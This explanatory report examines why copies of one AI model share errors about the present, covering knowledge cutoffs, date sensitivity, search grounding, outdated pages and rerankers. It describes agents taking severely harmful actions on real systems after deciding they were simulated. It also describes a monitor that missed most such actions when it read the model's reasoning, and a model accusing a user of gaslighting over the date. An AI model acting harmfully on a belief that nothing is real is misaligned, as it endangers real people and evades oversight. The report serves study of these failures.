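# Reducing date-driven errors shared by many copies of an AI model: search, date prompts, updates, cutoff disclosure and calibrated uncertainty

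## Why copies of one model get the present wrong together

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The developer then saves the weights and runs copies of them on many servers. A person chatting with an assistant, a company using it for customer service and a programmer calling it from code may all be using the same weights at the same time. Here, *fleet* means all the running copies of one model, across users and products.

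Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a comment that Willison (2024) reposted that every server loads the same model file and runs the same software, and that the file does not change after launch. Clinton was explaining why the model does not drift, but the same setup means that any information missing from the file is missing on every server. Much of that missing information concerns the present, such as who holds an office, which rule is in force, what a product costs and what day it is.

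### The knowledge cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data contains nothing. For example, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for the model Claude Fable 5. The cutoff limits a model's *stored knowledge*, meaning what it can answer from its weights without search or supplied documents. Coverage before the cutoff is also uneven. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes it as solid on common topics and thin on rare, niche or recent ones.

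A model's tested knowledge can therefore end before its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) calls the point where it ends the *effective cutoff* and estimates it by measuring how well a model predicts documents from successive months. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) instead tests models with 1,713 questions about news events and looks for the date at which the answers suddenly get worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it places the drop at September 2023, while the developer's stated cutoff is July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021.

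Developers seldom keep training a model on each month's news. Pęzik and colleagues explain that such training is impractical for large models and can damage older knowledge and skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The weights therefore stay fixed between releases, while the *time since cutoff*, the gap between the knowledge cutoff and the day of use, keeps growing.

A model has no clock, and its weights stay the same as time passes, so nothing in them tracks the gap between its training data and the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that a model given no date falls back on a default year that comes from its training data. To use the real date, a model has to get it from outside, and in many products software writes the date into the text that the model reads before the user's message.

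### Same weights, same input, same mistake

A model's weights and the input text together determine how probable each possible next word is. If the software always takes the most probable word, two copies with the same input should produce the same answer, and in controlled conditions they do. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, reran tests with the date and the rest of the setup fixed and got byte-for-byte identical output. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, ran three sets of multiple-choice questions on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, twice a day for a week, and the two scores from the same day matched every time.

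In live products, copies of one model tend to err together, but not always. These products usually pick words partly at random, so two copies may phrase an answer differently, and occasionally only one of them is wrong. Server load can also affect answers, because it changes how many requests a server processes in a batch. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the batch size alone, with the date held fixed, switched 4.2% of test items between right and wrong.

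Copies of a model are more likely to share some kinds of error than others. Researchers at Anthropic have split reasoning models' errors into a systematic part, which recurs in every run, and a random part, which varies between runs. Errors about facts that changed after the cutoff are probably mostly systematic. If the weights put 95% of the probability on a minister who has since resigned, about 19 copies in 20 will name that minister, and asking again does not supply the missing news. Making the outputs more random may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which one model's outputs stayed similar across different prompts and randomness settings.

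### Staleness and date sensitivity

Two different problems produce shared errors about the present, and they need different treatment.

*Staleness* is error caused by facts that changed after the cutoff. For example, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The model, whose knowledge seems to end around October 2023, relied on older American standards with higher thresholds and did not indicate that its information might be out of date. Until somebody updates the weights or supplies the new rule, every safety officer who asks a copy of the model that question is likely to get an answer that errs in the same direction, toward allowing too much lead.

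*Date sensitivity* is a change in a model's output caused only by a change in the date it is given. The date line that software adds to a prompt can change a model's answer even when the right answer doesn't depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues show that the small model Llama-3.2-3B answered a multiple-choice exam question differently when the date moved by two days and everything else stayed fixed. In a fleet running with those settings, every copy would switch its answer to that question when the date line changed.

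Zahran and colleagues tested six open models on four standard tests and found that moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items between right and wrong. They call this share *churn*. For two dates picked at random from 2024 to 2026, median churn was 6.6%. The overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because newly correct items largely offset newly incorrect ones. These were fairly small models, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also saw GPT-5.1's accuracy on one test vary by up to 4% over their week.

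Staleness and date sensitivity also differ in how far they spread. A law passed last month is missing from every model whose training data ended before it, whoever built the model, so staleness can affect several fleets at once. Date sensitivity seems to stay within one fleet, because the dates that lower accuracy depend on the model and the kind of question. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared nine models over all the dates of 2024, a given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction relative to their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

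### Why the average error rate is not enough

Developers and testers usually summarize reliability as an average, such as a model getting 2% of questions about the present wrong. For a fleet of copies, that average leaves out how often the copies are wrong together, which a simple model of shared causes can show.

A *shared cause* is one input, service or property that many copies depend on and that can make them all err at once. Let it be active on a given day with probability q. On a day when it is active each copy errs with probability a, and on other days with probability b. Once the state of the cause is settled, the copies err independently of one another. The mean error rate is then

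p = qa + (1 − q)b.

In a very large fleet the independent part averages out, so the share of copies in error is almost exactly a on active days and b on the rest. The first value differs from the mean by (1 − q)(a − b) and the second by q(a − b), in the other direction. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how often each kind of day occurs gives the variance of the share in error:

q(1 − q)(a − b)².

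Fleet size does not appear in this expression, so running more copies does not reduce the variance. The variance falls when the cause becomes rarer or the gap between a and b narrows.

The same thing can be put in terms of the correlation r between the errors of any two copies, where r = 0 means independence and r = 1 means that they always err together. For N copies, the variance of the share in error is

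p(1 − p) × (1/N + (1 − 1/N)r).

The 1/N term comes from ordinary chance and shrinks as the fleet grows, but the r term remains. For large N the two expressions describe the same quantity, so r = q(1 − q)(a − b)² / [p(1 − p)].

Take a million copies, each answering one question a day, with p = 2%. The expected number of errors is 20,000 a day whatever the correlation. The spread around that number, measured by the standard deviation, is another matter:

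| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance that a second copy is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | about 140 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | about 14,000 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | about 44,000 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | about 99,000 | 51% |

If errors are independent, almost every day has between 19,500 and 20,500 wrong answers. A standard deviation of 99,000 around a mean of 20,000 means that the distribution is very lopsided, since there cannot be fewer than zero errors. One way to get r = 0.5 is for some cause to make every copy wrong about one day in 99, with an error rate of 1% on all other days. An ordinary day then has 10,000 errors, half the average, and the rare day has a million. The long-run error rate is 2% in both cases, and a test of the correlated copies on an ordinary day would show only 1%.

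The last column of the table is relevant to the common safeguard of asking again or having one copy check another. If errors were independent, a second copy would repeat the first one's mistake only 2% of the time. At r = 0.5, it repeats the mistake about half the time, and the million copies provide roughly as much evidence as two independent copies would.

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true value will vary with the kind of question. But 0.5 is not implausible. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three different companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be easy to miss in a test, multiplies the spread in the table a hundredfold.

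The formula simplifies by treating each day as an independent draw, which suits a date line or search service that fails occasionally. But once the world has changed, a stale fact can cause errors every day until an update arrives, so errors accumulate over time as well as across copies.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The general worry behind these sums is called *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It comes from farming, where one disease can destroy all the crops in a region planted with a single variety.

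Kleinberg and Raghavan's own result goes beyond the crop analogy because the harm doesn't require a shock such as disease. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a common algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases in which the algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better overall if both firms used their own evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the second to hire has to take the next name on the same imperfect list, whereas a separate ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the candidates. A tool that is more accurate for each user can therefore still leave the group worse off.

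Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea from identical systems to systems that share parts, such as training data. They measured the effect by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than independence predicts. For two copies with p = 2% and r = 0.5, both fail on 1.02% of questions, compared with 0.04% under independence, a ratio of about 25. In their experiments, shared training data reliably raised the ratio. Building different systems on one base model gave mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted the base. The systems they tested were older and simpler than today's assistants, but a fleet is a more extreme case than any of them because its copies share every weight.

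*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two sources of joint failure. Some failures come from randomness in the training procedure, and training several models on the same data helps with these. Others come from the data. If a group of people is missing from the shared sample, every model trained on it may misjudge them, and only more data can fix this. Staleness closely resembles the second kind, because the training data doesn't include events after the cutoff. Retraining on the same data can't recover those events, so any remedy has to bring in outside information or make the model less sure of itself.

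In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that several familiar objections to monoculture fail. Their main case is hiring. If 90 firms fill 90 jobs from 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This argument does not apply to errors about the present, because the number of wrong answers is not fixed. When a million copies give the wrong lead limit, this does not lead a million other people to get the right one. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm makes faults easier to find and remove, which does apply here. One correction to a shared model reaches every user at once, and the remedies for staleness depend heavily on this.

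### Two questions for each remedy

Every copy depends on a remedy that reaches them all at once, so each remedy should be assessed for both how far it lowers the mean error rate and which new shared cause of error it adds. A remedy can lower the mean and still leave the number of errors varying widely from day to day. Suppose one halves the mean in the example above, from 2% to 1%, but ties all the remaining errors to one service that fails completely one day in a hundred. The expected number of errors drops to 10,000 a day, but the standard deviation is still about 99,000.

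Five remedies are in use or under study. *Search grounding* has the model look up current documents and base its answer on them. *Date injection* has software put the current date in the text the model reads before the user's message. A *knowledge refresh* adds newer facts to the model's weights, by new training or by editing. *Cutoff disclosure* tells users, or the model itself, where its knowledge ends. Training for *temporal calibration* tries to make the model's stated confidence about today's date, and about which facts still hold, match how often it is right.

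## Search grounding: deciding to look, and believing what is found

Search grounding gives a model newer facts when somebody asks a question, without changing its weights. A copy that looks up the European lead limit can find the 2024 rule that its training data lacks.

In the usual design, the model decides whether to search. Its prompt describes a search tool, and the model can write a search request instead of an answer. Software sends the request to a search engine and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model then searches again or answers. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, the broader technique of fetching documents for a model to use in its writing.

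To answer correctly using search, the model has to judge that the question depends on current information, write a query that finds the right pages, rely on those pages more than on its stored knowledge, and write the answer from them. The search engine supplies only the pages, which can be planted, outdated or missing. The model's steps depend on weights and instructions that the copies share, so a recurring error in any step tends to affect every copy.

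### Deciding to search

Searching costs money and keeps the user waiting, so chatbots don't do it for every question. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that chatbots rely on automated routing to decide when to search, and that the companies don't disclose how the routing works.

Models usually search when a question plainly concerns recent events. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested several models on questions that always required a search. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them and answered the rest from memory.

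Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, show how much the wording matters. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions based on news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, and another 200 about general knowledge. They believe the articles were published after the cutoffs of all the models they tested. One news question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included a "not enough information" option. When search was available, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast used it for about 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones.

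About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". The models searched much less often when the cue was missing:

| Model | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The test's instructions told Grok and Mistral to search only for current information or obscure facts, which probably made them search less often. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a fault in the test software.

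For a fleet, it matters whether the copies all skip searching on the same questions. Asking again would usually bring up the news if each copy of GPT-5 mini skipped searching on a random 18% of the questions without a cue, but not if every copy skipped it on the same 18%. Pathirage and Srijomkwan ran each question once, so their data can't distinguish these cases, but the strong effect of wording suggests that a good part of the skipping is systematic.

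Even the questions without a cue may be too easy a test. They are mostly about details that the model has never seen, and having no answer ready may itself prompt a search. The lead-limit question is harder because it contains no word like "current" and the model has an outdated answer ready. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognize such questions. One possible reason is that the models rarely searched when they already knew the answer, as in the 1% search rate on general knowledge. Nothing in the weights marks a stored answer as outdated, so a model probably treats a rule that changed last year much like one that has stood for decades.

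Models also differ in how often they acknowledge gaps in their knowledge, and a model that seldom detects a gap has little to prompt a search. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" when they lacked an answer. On questions about events after the last drop in each model's knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 32%.

A model can also report that it lacks information without searching for it. Mistral Small didn't search on 152 of the news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although its search tool could have supplied it. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Declining to answer is much better than giving a wrong answer, but the model missed most of the benefit of search here.

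A company's instructions to its chatbot are another shared cause. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Many of the prompts did not need a search, so a higher rate isn't necessarily better, but with rates this far apart, the models can't all be right about when to search.

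They then swapped instructions between OpenAI models, using versions that people had extracted and published. Per thousand prompts, o4-mini searched on 634 under its own instructions and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat, a drop of 156. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.3-chat never searched on more than 169 under any of the instructions. Still, a single edit to a company's search instructions may cause every copy that uses them to skip searches it used to make.

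### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, United States forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise and suggested that he had seen misinformation. Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

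Wired attributed the errors to knowledge cutoffs, and the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagreed. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when to search. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on comparing two answers, without a log of what ChatGPT did on the first day. Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and supposed that OpenAI had patched it, which would explain the correct answer on January 5 equally well.

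A Perplexity spokesperson was more specific, telling Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. A filter like this is a clear example of a shared cause, because it probably treats similar questions from different users the same way, and shocking news leads many people to ask similar questions at once.

In a separate test, Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed that he had. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but presented them as speculation and rejected the premise. More frequent searching might have prevented the error that Wired saw, but it would not have helped here because ChatGPT already had the information.

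These accounts come from a handful of conversations, so the share of users who received a denial is unknown. If most copies behaved like the one Barrett used, the error rate was close to 100% for a few hours on a question that many people were asking.

### Writing the query

To search, a model has to turn the conversation into a short query. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the models' queries had fewer than about 15. The words in a first query came mostly from the user's message and the earlier conversation. Later queries were more specific, with exact dates, places and names. The share of words that seemed to come from the model's stored knowledge was small but grew with each round of searching.

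A model's outdated facts can get into its search query. If a model that hasn't been given the date adds its default year to a query about tax allowances, the search engine will favor pages about the wrong tax year. A query that names a minister who has left office will tend to return old articles about that minister. The results would then seem to confirm the model's outdated information, and the answer would cite them. An outdated answer with citations is arguably worse than one from memory, because the user has more reason to trust it.

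There is little evidence on how often this happens. Amani and colleagues found that some query words come by this route but most do not, which suggests that the problem is limited when the user supplies the names and dates. It is likely to be worse for vague questions, where the model has to fill in more.

Sending several queries offers some protection, because one good query may expose a wrong assumption in another. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. But the same model generates all the queries for a prompt from the same conversation, so a mistaken assumption that the year is 2024 may appear in every one.

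### Believing the results

Search results may contradict what the model learned in training, and the model then has to decide which to believe. That decision can depend heavily on the kind of evidence it gets, as an episode with Google's Gemini 3 shows. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model early, in November 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection. When Karpathy told it the date, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery and gaslighting. After it gained access to live information, it accepted the date and apologized.

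Without search, the model's only evidence for the claim was the user's word, which conflicted with its training data, and users do sometimes try to trick chatbots. Its resistance was therefore understandable, though a model that allowed for time passing after training would have had little reason to doubt the claim. Search resolved the disagreement in that conversation.

Search results do not always correct a model's assumptions about the date. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro posted four examples in which the model had search results but still had trouble with the present. The user could read an account of the model's reasoning before each answer. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning treated news from 2026 as possible satire or an alternate reality. When asked about leading language models, it treated real products released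 after its training data as speculation. In another case, it took the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. The user reported that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of effort treating the present as hypothetical.

One user chose these examples because they were odd, so they can't show how common the behavior is. They do show that a correct final answer can come from a fragile process, which a tester who scored only the answers would have missed.

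Some simple arithmetic shows why more search results may not help. Suppose the results report something very surprising, and there are two possible explanations. Either the event happened, which the model gives a prior probability h, or somebody made the results up for a story or a test, with prior probability t. If the model would expect to see the same results in both cases, the probability that the event is real comes to

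h / (h + t).

With h = 0.001 and t = 0.01, this is about 9%. If t is only 0.0001, it is about 91%. The expression doesn't include the number of articles, because a convincing fake could contain ten matching reports as easily as one. Models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it captures the logic of reasoning like Gemini's. Evidence that a fake would be unlikely to include would help, as would a model that assigns a lower probability to being tested or a higher probability to the world having changed since its cutoff.

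Both h and t come largely from training, so all copies start with roughly the same doubts. Nearly all of them would believe reports of an ordinary election result, but most could remain unconvinced by reports of a sufficiently strange event, even if each ran its own search and found different articles.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan report results that look similar but are probably less informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, declined to answer 79 news questions after apparently searching, and in 31 of those cases its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that a fault in their own software kept the search results from reaching the final answer. If so, the model was rejecting the date in the question without having seen any supporting documents, much as Gemini 3 did offline.

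Training models to trust documents more would reduce this kind of error but could introduce others. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones rested on a false premise or left out necessary context. Adding search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 24.0% on average and lowered the models' success at declining the unanswerable ones by 12.8%. That drop was largest for questions that left out context, because the models searched for support for an answer that did not exist. For a question about an event that has not happened yet, "nobody knows" may be the only correct reply, and a model that has just read several related articles seems less likely to give it.

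### Agents that treat the present as simulated

Doubt about the present is more serious when a model can act. A chatbot that treats the news as fiction may still answer correctly, but an agent (a model that runs commands or uses websites on its own) may decide that an action is harmless because it believes nothing around it is real.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines test runs in which Claude models reached real systems. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic wanted to know whether the models could have recognized that the systems were real.

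Researchers showed separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during its run, without the rest of the run. Those instances judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly described only 1% that way, described 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. An internal research model judged 66% to be likely signs of a real system when shown them out of context and 31% in context, although these figures cover only a period in which the model was actively debating the question.

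The model had the same weights in both conditions, so it was able to recognize the evidence. The context, including the model's own earlier conclusions, seems to have overridden that ability. A fresh copy that sees only the evidence could therefore be a useful check against this kind of error, even though its weights are the same. A checker that also reads the first copy's reasoning may lose this advantage. Anthropic's monitor, based on another Claude model, flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

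Dates played some part in this. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier report from July, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged the environment. When researchers later paused the run and asked how likely the target was to be real, the model said 5% and gave a "simulated clock" as one of its reasons. The internal research model speculated that it was inside a "future-dated" replica of the internet. In one of Anthropic's later stress tests, a model that saw a stated date of August 1, 2026 dismissed it, reasoning that the real year was 2025.

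The dates were one reason among several. The models were also told in their prompt that they were offline, and they misread security certificates and other technical details. Anthropic's experiments mostly varied those other cues, so it is unclear how much the dates contributed. Anthropic found no single root cause but suggested that training may have played a role, because many training tasks take place in simulated environments and models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In the formula above, this would mean a high t in every copy.

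A false belief about the date would predictably make that habit worse. If a model assumes the year is 2025, every copy will treat a correctly set clock in 2026 as wrong, whatever machine it is using. The mismatch also grows with the time since cutoff, so a model could in principle become more likely to doubt real systems over time, even if its weights never change.

In simulated versions of the scenario, Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, which makes the result hard to apply to real systems. But it suggests that judging the environment to be simulated was closely tied to the harmful behavior, and Anthropic notes that models may not be able to make that judgment reliably.

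### What search gains on recent events

Search still helps a great deal when models use it. The news questions from Pathirage and Srijomkwan allow a comparison of models with and without search. The percentages of wrong answers without search are calculated from each model's reported accuracy and the number of questions it attempted. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Search tool | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
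|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | off | 37% | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | on | 83% | 14% | 4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | off | 24% | 70% | 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | on | 83% | 16% | 2% |
| Mistral Small | off | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Small | on | 42% | 47% | 11% |

Most of the gain for GPT-5 mini and Grok came from questions they had previously declined to answer. Wrong answers also fell by roughly three quarters, which matters more for shared error because a wrong answer repeated by a million copies does much more harm than a million refusals. Mistral gained little because it seldom searched.

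These figures probably understate what search can do, because the models are fairly small ones from 2025 and some of the questions were faulty. A few referred to "the article" without naming it, and at least one had an answer key with an impossible date. On the other hand, the multiple-choice format let models guess from the options, which they couldn't do with open questions. Without search, they were right on 69% to 79% of the news questions they chose to answer, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options.

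On everyday prompts, the gains are smaller and vary more between models. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search disabled. Another model scored the answers for factuality out of 5. Search raised the score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3. The score fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the most. These scores are rough, since people who rated the same answers came within one point of the scoring model only 67% to 77% of the time.

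All four models still scored lower on prompts where they searched than on prompts where they chose not to. Amani and colleagues take this to mean that search doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. That may be right, but the prompts that lead to a search may also be harder, and the comparison can't rule this out.

They have more direct evidence that models mix stored knowledge into answers that look well sourced. They split the answers into individual claims and checked each against the pages the model had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages, cited or not, so they probably came from the weights. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right beside them. A model answering a question about a new tax rule may therefore take the new rate from a government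 page and an old threshold from memory, without showing the reader which is which. If the old threshold is firmly stored, many copies of the model will add the same one.

Forecasting is a more demanding test because articles published before an event can't contain its outcome, so the model has to combine recent news with a broader understanding of the situation. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai et al., 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates new forecasting questions from the news every day and had 31,510 questions when the paper came out. Accuracy fell as the models' training data aged. Retrieving news articles could raise accuracy, but the decline continued.

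One plausible reason is that news articles assume a lot of background. A report on this week's coalition talks may not explain who the parties are, why the last government fell or which leaders dislike each other. Someone who has followed the news for a year has this background, but a model with a year-old cutoff lacks it and may also lack the information needed to search for it. Every copy of the model can therefore retrieve accurate, current articles and still have the same outdated picture of the wider situation.

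*OracleProto* (2026) lists several newer forecasting benchmarks. ForecastBench and FutureX continually collect questions about events that have not yet been resolved. BTF uses questions about past events and limits searches to saved copies of the web. This limit matters because a single page published after the event can give away the answer, which would make search look better at improving forecasts than it is. These benchmarks mainly measure how well models forecast, and the evidence that accuracy keeps falling despite retrieval still seems to come mainly from Daily Oracle. If accuracy falls because models lack background knowledge, retrieving more articles for each question will solve only part of the problem, and the models will also need newer knowledge in their weights.

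## Errors that many copies take from the same search results

When copies of a model search instead of answering from their shared weights, they still share sources, because similar questions produce similar queries, which return much the same pages. If the top pages on a topic are wrong, a large share of the copies may repeat the mistake.

Suppose that 10% of the pages about a new tax rule give the wrong rate, and that each copy reads five pages and follows the majority. If every copy picked its own five pages at random, about 0.9% of copies would get the rate wrong. If a search engine gave all the copies the same five pages, also chosen at random, there would be a 0.9% chance that every copy got it wrong, and otherwise none would. The mean error rate is the same in both cases, but the correlation r between the copies' errors rises from 0 to 1.

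Real results are less uniform than this. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that Google's AI summaries of image searches changed when the same search was repeated. A bad page also affects only the questions that lead to it. Because a fleet answers questions on thousands of topics, errors from individual pages partly average out in the daily total. A failure of the search service, however, affects every topic at once.

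### Outdated pages

Old pages stay on the web after the facts change. A search for the European lead limit may return the 2024 rule alongside years of guidance written for the old one, and an engine that ranks pages by topic won't necessarily put the new rule first.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this does in *HoH*. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024, and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with its current and outdated answers. This produced 96,124 questions, and they tested models on 10,000 of them. The conditions were fairly favorable, since the prompt included the current date, the time of each document's last change, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information.

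They also built a search engine that held current and historical versions of the articles. When it ranked documents by their wording alone, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalizing older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

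To test how models handle a mixed set of results, Ouyang and colleagues gave them one current passage and two similar passages that did not contain the answer, then added one outdated passage. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Outdated passage | Correct | No clear answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | absent | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | present | 81% | 5% | 15% |
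| Llama 3.1 8B | absent | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | present | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | absent | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | present | 54% | 26% | 20% |

Adding one outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though the models were still given the right answer. The extra length doesn't explain this, because giving Llama 3.1 70B six irrelevant passages instead of one changed its rate of wrong answers by less than a percentage point. When the search found only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers. When it found neither outdated nor current passages, they were seldom right but more often admitted that they did not know, so finding only outdated passages did more harm than finding neither.

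The order of the passages also mattered, and the best order depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, at 62% compared with 41% for the newest first. Sorting search results by date can therefore make the copies of one model more accurate and the copies of another much less accurate, and a developer can only find out which by testing the particular model.

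Recognizing which passage is current seems to help most. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 93% of the time when it correctly labeled both the current and the outdated passage, and 25% of the time when it labeled neither correctly. Some of that gap may be because the questions in the second group were harder. But the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, correctly labeled outdated passages only 41% of the time, so there is a lot of room for improvement through training.

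These are small models from 2024, and the outdated documents in the test are earlier versions of the same articles, which look almost identical to the current ones. Old pages on the real web differ more. For both reasons, the size of the drop may not carry over to today's assistants. The problem persists, though. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test in which staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an answer came from an old page or from old weights, because both usually contain the same old fact.

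### Newer dates on unchanged text

Favoring newer pages is the obvious defense against outdated ones, but it gives people a reason to fake the date on a page. Many search systems collect candidate passages by matching words, then use a language model to order them, a step called reranking. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an invented date could change that order.

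Seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several open ones, ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard collections. Invented publication dates were then added to the passages, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last place, with each passage dated a year later than the one above it. The text was otherwise unchanged. When the models ranked the passages again, the top ten were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than before, depending on the model and the collection. Passages moved by about two to five places on average, and one moved by 95.

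Part of that shift would appear even if the models ignored dates. The top ten passages start out with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling makes the top ten newer on average. The next ten places are better evidence because passages can move into them from higher or lower ranks, and these places also became newer for every model. The models probably do prefer newer passages, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest.

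In a second test, Fang and colleagues gave four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then added a 1980 date to the passage each model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other. On average, the models reversed up to 25% of their choices. Larger models were generally less sensitive to dates, but all of them were affected.

This can cause errors even when nobody intends to deceive. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor edits, such as typo corrections, that reset the displayed date without changing the substance. A page with the old lead limit could therefore rank above one with the new limit after a formatting fix, and every copy that used the same reranker would then read the outdated page first. The age penalty that Ouyang and colleagues tried could make the same mistake if it relied on the displayed date.

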